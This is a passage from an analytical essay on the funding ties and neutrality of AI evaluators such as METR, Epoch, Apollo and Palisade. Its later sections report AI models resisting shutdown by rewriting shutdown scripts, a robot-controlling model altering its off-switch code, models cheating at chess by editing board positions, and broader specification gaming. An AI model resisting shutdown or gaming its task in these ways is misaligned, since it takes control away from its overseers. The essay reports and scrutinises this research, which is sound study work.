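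Tallinn's support for a moratorium is weaker evidence than it looks, though. He risks little by calling for something that no government seems about to do. He would also let companies keep selling their existing models, so a halt that applied to everyone could protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, although it would still destroy much of the growth that investors have paid for.

### From a donor's shares to an evaluator's budget

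Epoch AI has the most direct link to Anthropic shares of any evaluator, although most critics have focused on METR. Epoch depends on Coefficient Giving for nearly all its donations and publishes benchmark results for models from Anthropic and its competitors, so a donor with Anthropic shares could prefer some results to others.

Even when an evaluator's funder holds shares in an AI company, the share price has only a diluted effect on the evaluator's income. Suppose a foundation has $18 billion, of which $8 billion is in Anthropic shares. It gives away 5% of its assets each year, or $900 million, and $20 million of that goes to one evaluator. If a harsh report lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, the foundation would lose $400 million, or 2.2% of its assets. If it then cut every grant in proportion, the evaluator would lose about $440,000 a year. If the shares became worthless, the evaluator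 would lose nearly $9 million a year, but a single evaluation is very unlikely to cause that.

The donor's reaction matters more than this arithmetic, because a donor who resented the report could refuse to renew any of the $20 million. How much an evaluator should worry about its donor's shares therefore depends on how the donor makes decisions. At Coefficient Giving, the people who investigate and approve grants are mostly employees, who don't own the shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away, though they know where the money comes from.

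METR's donor list does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, although it ends with a reference to "many others". METR's clearest link to an Anthropic shareholder is through Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The amount the fund recommended for METR in 2025 was small compared with METR's share of the Canary project.

Money from Coefficient Giving may also have reached METR through RAND, METR's partner in Canary. Reportedly, about $10 million went from Coefficient Giving to a program at RAND and from there to METR. Coefficient Giving does fund RAND, and RAND and METR have worked together, but neither fact shows who decided that METR should get the money. There are at least three possibilities:

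- Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would go to METR. Coefficient Giving would then be METR's donor in all but name.
- RAND had a budget for this kind of research and chose METR itself. METR would then have had to please RAND, which doesn't depend on any one AI safety donor.
- RAND hired METR to do part of a project. The money would then be a payment for work, and the terms of the contract would matter most.

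The terms of the two grants would show which of these is right. The reported sum alone can't.

Critics infer much more from such chains. Bass argues that METR depends on the growth of Anthropic's stock because the organizations behind METR would shrink without it, and concludes, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." This doesn't follow unless he can show that a large part of METR's income comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, that this money depends on their Anthropic shares rather than on their much older fortune, and that METR's staff adjust their findings accordingly. The first claim conflicts with what METR has published about its donors, unless the unnamed donors gave very large amounts.

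Some of METR's individual donors are from Jane Street. GIC (2026), the Singaporean state investor, lists Jane Street among the significant investors in Anthropic's funding round that year, so people who share in Jane Street's profits could gain a little if Anthropic does well. This link is hardly worth counting, and it is very unlikely to lead a METR researcher to soften a report, because Jane Street makes money from many trades and METR has other donors.

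### The money from Anthropic's public offering

The share of AI safety money that depends on Anthropic's success is likely to grow. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. At the offering price, the fund would be worth about $75 billion and the founders' gifts $112 billion. Each sum is far larger than what Coefficient Giving commits to AI safety in a year. Much of the new money may go to unrelated causes such as global health, but even a small fraction would change who pays for AI evaluation.

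Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the value of these planned donations depends on Anthropic's share price. A charity expecting $100 million in shares would receive only $60 million if the price fell by 40%. Anthropic also matches some employees' gifts at up to three to one. If an employee gave an evaluator $100,000 and the full match applied, Anthropic would add $300,000, so three quarters of the money would come from the company.

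METR's rule against donations from frontier company employees would exclude such a gift, as well as gifts from the founders while they work at Anthropic. Evaluators without such a rule will soon have to decide whether to accept these gifts. According to Pollard, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Refusing direct donations may also become less effective if Anthropic's staff give heavily to pooled funds, because evaluators that rely on those funds will come to depend on Anthropic's share price. An evaluator that refuses pooled money too may struggle to find donors who care about AI risk and whose money doesn't come from Anthropic.

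### The dispute over METR in September 2026

METR's ties attracted wide attention only when it seemed about to gain real authority. Two days after Amodei's essay on embedded evaluators, Bass published his accusations and called for a congressional investigation. SE Gyges asked in the title of another post that month, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Curi (2026) reported in the September 18 Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety and benchmarking groups were too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR, among others, for links to effective altruism and to the companies they would be policing. Curi cited the marriage of one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who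 had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also cited an Anthropic employee's recent move to METR.

METR replied that it takes no money from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The second reply is a good but incomplete answer to the most serious version of the charge, that someone investigated a company while married to a member of its foundation's board, because board appointments usually take time to arrange. It also covers only that investigation. METR has since become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so it now has to consider the marriage whenever it decides who works on OpenAI.

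The investigation gives little sign that METR went easy on OpenAI. METR reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company, a finding that OpenAI can't have welcomed. A skeptic could answer that the break-in was already public and that a gentle report would have looked absurd. METR published much of the evidence, so readers can judge some of this themselves.

Ties to effective altruism and ties to AI companies raise different concerns about bias. A researcher who belongs to the effective altruism movement may share its view that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which would be a reason to expect alarming reports, whereas a researcher with friends at Anthropic might be expected to write lenient ones. Critics who raise both concerns together leave it unclear what they think METR has got wrong.

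According to Curi, the White House prefers that the industry find ways to police itself. That position is also hard to reconcile with its officials' doubts, because if evaluators are unreliable for being too close to the companies, the companies themselves must be even less reliable. The officials' objection makes more sense if effective altruism bothers them, or if they would like other firms to do the testing.

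Other candidates could evaluate AI models in place of METR, but each would have different conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, has few obvious links to effective altruism, but it evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations look only at performance. Elon Musk suggested that AI companies in the US and China review one another's models, but rival companies have an interest in finding fault. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack.

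### Staff who move between companies, donors and evaluators

In November, Bak-Coleman drew an interactive map of the links between AI companies, effective altruism charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, followed by a simpler version. In his summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up supposedly independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

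One of his examples is Page Hedley, the chief executive and co-founder of Guidelight, which sets safety standards for AI companies. Hedley earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which effective altruism donors have supported. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding advisor at Transluce.

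Dattani's link is relevant to the assessment of OpenAI, where METR and Transluce are both embedded assessors. Readers may treat agreement between two evaluators as stronger evidence than a single finding, but the second finding adds less if the same people helped to build both organizations. A founding advisor probably has little influence on how Transluce scores a test, so the reduction should be small.

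Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He was also on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Open Philanthropy, which supplies most of Epoch's donations, therefore has a co-founder working at a company whose models Epoch tests. This would matter a great deal if Karnofsky still had a say over the grants, but much less if he has only known the people who do for a long time.

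The usual defense of such links is that few people know the subject. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do. In a small field, many links would arise even if nobody planned to influence anyone. For example, if an evaluator had 30 employees, each of whom had previously worked at one of 20 other organizations chosen at random, there would be a 79% chance that at least one came from any particular organization, such as Anthropic.

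The small size of the field explains these ties, but it doesn't remove the conflicts of interest they create. A former Anthropic employee who still owns shares has a financial interest in the company regardless of the field's size. An evaluator can require new employees to sell their shares and keep them away from their old team's work for a year or two. It can do much less about friendships or an employee's hope of returning to a company that pays better.

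People who move between AI companies and evaluators don't always remain loyal to the companies. Two months after resigning, Jacob Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public. People who leave a company over its conduct may judge it more harshly than an outsider would, and they know where to look for problems.

Bak-Coleman argues that the real issue is whether the public can trust the structure, and he uses METR's own test to assess it. METR asks its staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if full details were published of every potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" between them and the evaluators.

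The comparison is effective but imperfect, because an oil investor who funds research on pollution usually hopes to hear that pollution is harmless, while Moskovitz and Tallinn have spent years paying people to look for dangers in AI. A closer parallel would be an oil billionaire who funded climate activists and called for a ban on drilling, and many people would find him puzzling rather than corrupt. METR's test also applies to the staff on an assessment, whereas Bak-Coleman extends it to donors, whose influence is more remote. He is right that a reasonable person might trust a report less after learning of the donors' shares, which harms the evaluator even if the shares have influenced nobody.

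He says that his map is not exhaustive, that he used AI extensively to make it, and that he would like to hear about errors. The map is useful as a list of links to investigate, but it can't show how strong any of them is.

### Exaggerating danger and going easy on a company

Bass makes two accusations at once: that METR can't afford to harm Anthropic, and that the same money pays for exaggerated warnings about AI. Many critics make only one of them. They need different evidence, because they predict different mistakes:

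| If an evaluator ... | its account of AI's dangers overall would be | its account of Anthropic, compared with rivals, would be |
|---|---|---|
| exaggerates danger | too alarming | fair |
| goes easy on every company that gives it access | too reassuring | fair |
| goes easy on Anthropic alone | roughly fair | too favorable |
| exaggerates danger and favors Anthropic | too alarming | too favorable |

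The last row shows how a single tie could produce both faults. A donor who fears AI and owns Anthropic shares might be pleased to read that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic is the most careful company building it. Anthropic could accept this message too. Its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they bought the shares anyway. But an evaluator would have to be alarming about the technology and gentle about one company's conduct, and it should be possible to look for that pattern.

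Some critics accuse METR of exaggeration. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* argues that METR's brief on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol presented a sixty-year-old failure as new, and that the apparent novelty helps to justify deeper access and a permanent role for evaluators. On this account, METR's motive would be its own importance rather than its donors' money. Readers can check whether the failure is old by comparing the brief with earlier research, but the claim about motive is a guess. METR could have asked for deeper access because it was needed.

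*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the more technical objection that the time horizon estimates have enormous confidence intervals, which METR's chart misleadingly hides, and that there are too few long tasks. Hiding the intervals would be a real fault in the presentation, but the true figure could be higher as well as lower, so the post is evidence of imprecision more than of exaggeration. The post also calls METR's work valuable, and it withdrew one of its three objections after a reader pointed out a mistake.

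Errors that are mostly in the same direction would be better evidence. If later and better measurements showed that nine or ten of an evaluator's ten estimates were too high, chance would be a poor explanation, since an evaluator equally likely to err in either direction would overestimate that often only about 1% of the time. Unpublished reassuring results would be stronger evidence still, though probably only a former employee could reveal them.

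A critic would have to compare companies to show favoritism. METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in the autumn of 2026, one on misalignment and one on automated research. A three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents came between them and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had also reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage a year earlier, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic showed it drafts with and without redactions.

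These reports are hard to compare fairly because METR was attacking a system at OpenAI but mostly judging a written argument at Anthropic. A successful attack produces a list of faults, while judging an argument tends to produce more qualified criticism. A fairer method would be to remove the companies' names from similar reports and ask outside experts whether the conclusions were as severe as the evidence warranted. If the experts consistently found that METR had been too mild about Anthropic but not about OpenAI, the accusation would deserve serious attention.

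METR may also have a reason to be lenient that is unrelated to shares. It developed an early version of the approach in which companies tie their safeguards to measurements of what their models can do. Many companies have since adopted policies built on that approach, including Anthropic's scaling policy. When METR reviews a report written under such a policy, it is partly judging its own idea. It could want the policy to look successful, or be especially annoyed by a company that applies it badly. METR's harsh review of Anthropic's February report suggests annoyance at least as much as a desire to make the policy look successful.

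People with similar ties have also been openly hostile to Anthropic. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI and co-founded Guidelight with Hedley, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe "Anthropic is the most likely company to get everyone killed." Guidelight is one of the organizations that Bak-Coleman describes as entangled with industry and effective altruism charities. Adler's willingness to say this to a national magazine suggests that those ties don't reliably protect Anthropic. However, Adler used to work for Anthropic's main rival, and his remark fits the accusation of exaggeration better than the accusation of leniency.

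## Neutral measurement as a stated aim

An evaluator accused of exaggerating danger, or of protecting a company, can answer that it only measures. That claim to neutrality has four parts:

- In choosing questions, a neutral evaluator is as willing to look into a reassuring possibility as an alarming one.
- Its methods would give the same result whatever its staff hoped to find.
- It reports unwelcome results as prominently as welcome ones.
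- It leaves policy recommendations to others.

An organization can be neutral in some of these respects and not in others. A group that studies only catastrophes could still run more careful tests than a group with no interest in them. The accuracy of a particular finding depends directly only on method and reporting. Recommendations matter indirectly, because they give an evaluator a stake in its later findings. An evaluator that has told a legislature that AI needs strict rules will find it awkward to report later that the danger was small.

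### What Epoch, METR and Apollo say they are for

Epoch AI makes the strongest claim to neutrality of the three. It says that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that the organization is "decidedly neutral" on the question. Some of its projects, such as the FrontierMath benchmark, may speed AI up, and others may slow it down. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies, but it may point out what a policy would do. For example, it might estimate how many developers a rule would cover above a given computing-power threshold, and add that lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep that number small. A lawmaker who wanted a narrow rule could take this as advice, but one who wanted a broad rule could use the same estimate, so Epoch's distinction between describing a policy's effects and recommending policies seems reasonable.

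Epoch doesn't claim to be neutral in choosing which questions to study. It has "an opinionated view on what questions are most important", which led it to look early at whether developers would run out of training data.

METR publishes evidence about AI's capabilities and risks "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It thinks humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. It also calls accurate and impartial assessments of companies its highest priority. These aims are compatible. A public health agency wants fewer people to catch measles, and few people would doubt its case counts for that reason. But the agency uses a case definition that other experts share, while METR designs many of its own tests.

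METR also makes policy recommendations. It employs policy staff, and its president leads its engagement with governments and AI labs, according to METR's *Chris Painter*. METR lists five responses to US government bodies between June 2023 and March 2025. The last, *Response to Request for Information* (2025), urged the government to lead the creation of standards for measuring dangerous capabilities and to prepare for rules that might require developers to report large training runs and accept outside oversight of their safety plans. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR wanted companies to track such incidents and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most of these proposals call for more measurement and access, which would also create more work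 for METR.

Apollo Research is the most open about wanting to change what governments and companies do. Its stated aim is "reducing extreme risks from frontier AI systems", and it says it advises governments and develops policy recommendations on scheming. Apollo's *Reducing the risk* describes its governance work as helping to "enable effective regulation". When it launched in 2023, Apollo hoped that demonstrating dangerous capabilities would shift the burden to AI companies to prove their models were safe. It also promised that if its tools proved inadequate for auditing potentially dangerous models, it would say so widely and argue against building and releasing such models.

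Apollo Research says its norms aim to preserve "our mission and scientific integrity", but the two could conflict. If the mission is to shift the burden of proof, a demonstration of a model behaving badly is more useful to it than an equally informative demonstration of a model behaving well.

Apollo Research's *Our current policy positions* begins with the statement that evaluations alone can't assure the safety of an AI system. This position goes somewhat against Apollo's commercial interest, since an organization that only wanted to sell evaluations would be unlikely to open with it.

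Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, and METR's president testified at a US Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, 2026. Hobbhahn called recent incidents "our warning shots", according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning readable by humans. His advice may well be right, but Apollo sells both evaluations and monitoring, so senators had reason to seek a second opinion from someone who sells neither. Daniel Kokotajlo, who sits on Apollo's board, also testified, but as head of the AI Futures Project.

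In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) presented METR's role more modestly. He thought it was critical for policymakers to have "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". At the hearing, he said that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some had spent days trying to hide their cheating.

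The table compares what the three organizations say they aim for, whether or not they achieve it:

| Is it meant to be neutral? | Epoch AI | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Partly: neutral on whether AI progress is good, but "opinionated" about which questions matter | No: looks for signs that developers could lose control of AI | No: looks for scheming |
| Method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
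| Reporting | Yes | Yes, even at the cost of influence | Partly: promises integrity, but has also wanted demonstrations to persuade |
| Policy recommendation | Yes: makes none | No: recommends standards and preparations for oversight | No: recommends evaluations, monitoring and readable reasoning |

All three promise sound methods, as any evaluator would, so readers can't use the promise to decide which of them to trust. Weak methods don't prove bias either. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. An inflated score would make AI look more alarming and the company more successful, even if METR intended neither.

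### Epoch's shares in AI companies

Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a hedge, much as an airline might buy oil futures without wanting oil prices to rise, so owning the shares is consistent with having no view on whether AI progress is good.

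Epoch's investments still give it a financial interest in the industry it measures, though probably a small one. Suppose an evaluator had $30 million, with a tenth of it in AI and chip companies. If one of its reports lowered the price of all those shares by 1%, the evaluator would lose $30,000, less than the cost of many research projects. Epoch's *Funders* page doesn't name the companies or state how much it has invested, though Epoch could easily publish both.

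The shares matter more in combination with Epoch's grants, nearly all of which come from a donor worried about AI. Both the donor and a shareholder may be receptive to news that AI is progressing quickly, even though they seem to want opposite things, because it confirms the danger the donor worries about and promises the shareholder higher profits. Epoch could therefore be neutral on whether progress is good and still be biased about how fast it is.

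### False alarms and missed dangers

Even an evaluator with no shares, donors or opinions about AI would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one when the evidence is incomplete. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that when such errors would harm people, scientists have to consider how bad each kind would be. An evaluator testing an AI model for dangers would therefore have to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed danger.

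Overestimating and underestimating a model's risk can both cause harm. METR told the US government that holding up a harmless model in testing delays its benefits, while discovering a dangerous capability late leaves it unsecured for longer. Alexander Titus, who develops benchmarks for AI in the life sciences at the University of Southern California, said in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office that a false positive could hold back new treatments for disease, and a false negative could let the technology advance without effective ways of measuring its risks.

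In an invented example, an evaluator gives a hacking test to 100 models, of which 10 are really dangerous and 90 are harmless. It has to choose a cutoff score above which it will call a model dangerous. A low cutoff catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more of the harmless ones. The last three columns add up the cost of the errors, with each false alarm counting as 1:

| Cutoff | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | Cost if a miss counts as 2 | Cost if a miss counts as 10 |
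|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 28 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 36 |
| 70% | 6 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 61 |

The best cutoff is 70% for someone who thinks the two errors equally bad, 50% for someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and 30% for someone who thinks it is ten times as bad. All three could agree that a model scored 40%, but only the third person would call it dangerous. More testing could reduce the number of errors, but it wouldn't settle how bad each one is.

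Because of inductive risk, a string of false alarms is only weak evidence that an evaluator is biased toward exaggeration. With the lowest cutoff, 18 of the evaluator's 19 errors are false alarms, even though it measured every model honestly and chose a sensible cutoff for someone who greatly fears a miss. Scores that were repeatedly too high would be much stronger evidence of bias, because the consequences of errors don't justify getting the score wrong.

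### Leaving the threshold to others

Evaluators can reply that they don't need to choose a cutoff. They can report that a model scored 40%, with a margin of error, and let a government or a company decide whether that is too dangerous. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a general version of this reply in the 1950s, when he argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Reporting only the measurement also seems more democratic, since an elected government has a better claim than a donor-funded nonprofit to decide how much risk the public should bear. METR's time horizon fits this approach quite well, because it is a length of time rather than a judgment about whether a model is too dangerous.

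But evaluators also have to make such choices before they have an estimate. In Douglas's main example, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed tumors. Evaluators face the same difficulty when a model behaves ambiguously. If a model clearly sabotages its task in 12 of 100 runs and acts suspiciously in another 10, the sabotage rate is 12% or 22%, depending on how the evaluator classifies the suspicious runs. An evaluator who greatly fears missing sabotage will be inclined to count them. The evaluator can reduce this problem by reporting both figures and publishing the 10 runs. If the company won't allow publication, readers have to accept the evaluator's classification or ignore the result.

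Some of evaluators' work also requires setting a threshold. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) discussed the role of METR's policy team in setting the capability levels that should trigger stronger security. METR also had to decide what counts as adequate support when it criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A reviewer who thinks a missed danger would be catastrophic will ask for more support than one who mainly fears delaying useful products. METR has to make that decision itself, but it can tell readers what standard it applied.

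Many readers also want a conclusion. If a report gives a score and a margin of error without explaining what they mean, a journalist or politician who may know much less about the test will probably interpret them instead. METR faced this problem in 2025 with a result that many of its own researchers had not expected.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

How an evaluator handles a result that conflicts with its beliefs can reveal something about its neutrality. METR's best-known example is the randomized trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

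Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with even odds, to be done either with any AI tools the programmer liked or with no generative AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They reported their own times and usually recorded their screens.

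| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed it had taken about 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the effect may have been tiny. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that 5 contributed. They warned that the result didn't mean AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to speed up the same programmers.

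Four months earlier, in a March 2025 response to the US government, METR had given a very different impression of AI. It wrote that AI's time horizon had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, and that if the trend continued, AI would handle month-long tasks within another five years. METR presented this finding, which it had not yet published in full, alongside its policy recommendations, so an official reading the document could not easily have separated the measurement from the advice.

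That forecast has not been exaggerated so far. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the time horizon of the best public models will pass a working month, about 167 hours, in less than a year, well before the date METR originally forecast. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

The trial and the time horizon can both be right because they measure different things. The time horizon measures what AI can do alone on tasks that a computer can score. The trial measured whether AI helped experts who already knew their projects well and had to satisfy demanding reviewers. An AI agent might write code that passes every automatic check but still needs an hour of repairs before reviewers will accept it.

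METR doesn't seem to have chosen the trial's question neutrally. In a progress report, METR (2025) discussed the trial under the heading "Early warning for AI R&D acceleration". AI that makes programmers much faster might also speed up the development of more powerful AI, which is one of METR's main worries. METR was looking for this danger, but it published a result suggesting that the danger was further away.

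### How METR chose its headline

METR (2025) acknowledged in its August notes on scientific communication that many of its researchers believed AI was advancing quickly and feared that humanity was unprepared. They worried that people would take the slowdown as proof that AI tools were useless. They considered titling their main chart something like "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which would have played down the slowdown.

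There was a good scientific case for a title about the gap between what programmers believed and what happened. That gap was much larger than the slowdown, and METR expected it to hold in more settings. But according to the notes, METR saw that a headline based on what it thought was the right lesson would mislead people if its view of AI was wrong. If METR was overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would hide evidence of that mistake. It led with "AI Slows Down Developers" and added context, such as the programmers' experience, in the title and subtitle.

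METR could have published the data without a summary, but decided against it because hurried readers would then write their own, with less knowledge and perhaps less care. METR had already seen a finding spread without its caveats when many people took the time horizon to apply to all kinds of work, although it covered only software tasks that a computer could score. In January 2026, METR published a further note to correct misinterpretations.

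In the notes, METR accepts that there can be a place for "advocacy-shaped" communication, but says that it generally puts accuracy first, even when this reduces its influence. It also says it avoids emotionally provocative tests that it doesn't consider meaningful.

The trial's headline result is decent evidence that METR reports unwelcome findings, but it also served METR's interests. If programmers can't tell whether AI is helping them, AI companies can't rely on asking their staff how much it helps, and the world needs outside measurement of the kind METR provides. METR later used this point to criticize the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report. The surprising result also brought METR attention and some credit for fairness. Publishing a dull, reassuring result would be a better test, because an evaluator would lose little by withholding it.

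### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now seemed to save time. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), but neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

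METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the real savings were probably larger. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

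Leaving out the tasks where AI saves the most time can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 20%, but if the programmer submits only the first eight to a trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

METR found reasons to distrust a small effect just when its researchers expected a large one. Examining only unwelcome results this closely would be biased, even if METR hid nothing. METR had also looked hard for flaws in the first trial, but judged that result sound enough to put in a headline.

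METR's explanation is convincing here because it rests on what the programmers said and on a problem that would clearly make the savings look smaller. METR published the data and the unadjusted results, which it called only very weak evidence of the size of the change. It didn't replace the 18% and 4% with a higher figure of its own. It planned to try other designs, such as shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. If one of those finds little benefit from AI, METR won't be able to blame missing tasks, and how it headlines that result will test its neutrality more than the 2025 headline did.

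## Warning policymakers as a stated aim

Unlike Epoch AI, Palisade Research does not claim to be neutral about where AI is heading. Its mission is to give people and institutions "the understanding needed to avoid permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". It thinks AI agents could permanently take control from humanity, and it runs experiments partly to persuade others of this. *About Palisade*, an earlier self-description, was blunter about policy: "aiming to slow potentially dangerous research and accelerate technical safety".

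Palisade's experiments are a good case for checking whether the aim of warning policymakers slants findings. Palisade published its records, and researchers at Google, whose model was among those tested, reran the best-known experiment.

### Briefings, headlines and donations

Palisade Research's December 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, reported that the organization had briefed dozens of policymakers over the past year, including members of Congress, and had hired Dave Kasten to lead a full-time presence in Washington. Palisade also shows officials other evaluators' work, such as METR's time horizons. In 2026 it planned to help policymakers draft proposals, and it wanted to be "the people they call" when they suddenly needed to understand something new.

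Palisade had enough money for about seven more months. It told potential donors that Time, The Wall Street Journal, Fox News and the BBC had covered its findings on shutdown and chess, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had referred to the shutdown work in The New York Times. It hoped to hire two to four research engineers and two or three science communicators, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund matching donations. Palisade's head of strategy, Eli Tyre, also supports grantmaking at that fund, so it matters whether he has any say over Palisade's own applications.

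It is reasonable for Palisade to show press coverage to donors who are paying for public warnings, but doing so gives it a financial reason to prefer striking results, since a finding that no journalist covers does little for the next appeal. Palisade has published at least one fairly reassuring result. In February 2025, it and RAND reported that training a model on biology texts probably wouldn't make it a better laboratory assistant, although training it on specific tasks probably would. In its appeal ten months later, Palisade mentioned its biosecurity work with RAND but not this finding.

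To show its influence, Palisade quoted Representative Scott Perry, who had cited its work at a House hearing. Perry said that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals" rather than those of its programmers. Palisade didn't correct the remark, although in both the shutdown and chess experiments the models were pursuing a goal that Palisade had given them.

### What Palisade tested

In the shutdown study, Palisade gave each model a simulated computer and a series of simple math problems. The model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it received a notice that running the command again would shut the computer down. The model could accept this and leave the task unfinished, or try to prevent the shutdown, for instance by rewriting the shutdown script. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as resistance, so a model that explored the computer before complying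 didn't count.

Palisade first reported shutdown resistance in OpenAI's models in mid-2025 and later extended the study to 13 models. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the study included more than 100,000 trials and that resistance reached 97% even under instructions not to interfere. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs without such instructions.

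When the user told the models to allow a shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to accept shutdown even if this interfered with the task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the instruction took "priority over literally any other instruction".

BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* points out that the same kind of instruction worked less well in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. This is worrying because developers often put their safety rules there.

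In February 2026, Palisade Research moved the test to a robot dog in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. A language model used the robot's camera to steer it on patrol around a room. When the model saw a person press a red shutdown button, it sometimes altered the code that would have switched the robot off. It prevented shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Instructing the model to allow the shutdown made this less common but didn't eliminate it in the simulation.

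Three cases in ten is a very imprecise result, compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%. The robot adds little to the evidence about why models resist. It does make a much better video than a math quiz, and Palisade launched a YouTube channel a week later.

In the simpler chess study, from February 2025, Palisade told models to win against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often tried to cheat without being prompted to, for example by changing the recorded positions of the pieces. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after Palisade told them that normal play wouldn't work.

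Later research supports the general finding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models from all the frontier AI companies and found that a wide variety of them engaged in specification gaming, meaning they satisfied the letter of their instructions but not the intent. The behavior became more common with reinforcement learning and with more reasoning effort.

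### The objection from Google DeepMind

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, offer a more mundane explanation for the shutdown results. They argue that the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that the instructions didn't make clear which took priority.

They rebuilt the experiment from transcripts Palisade had released and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a run as a failure unless the model immediately ran the command that would shut it down.

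| Conditions for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
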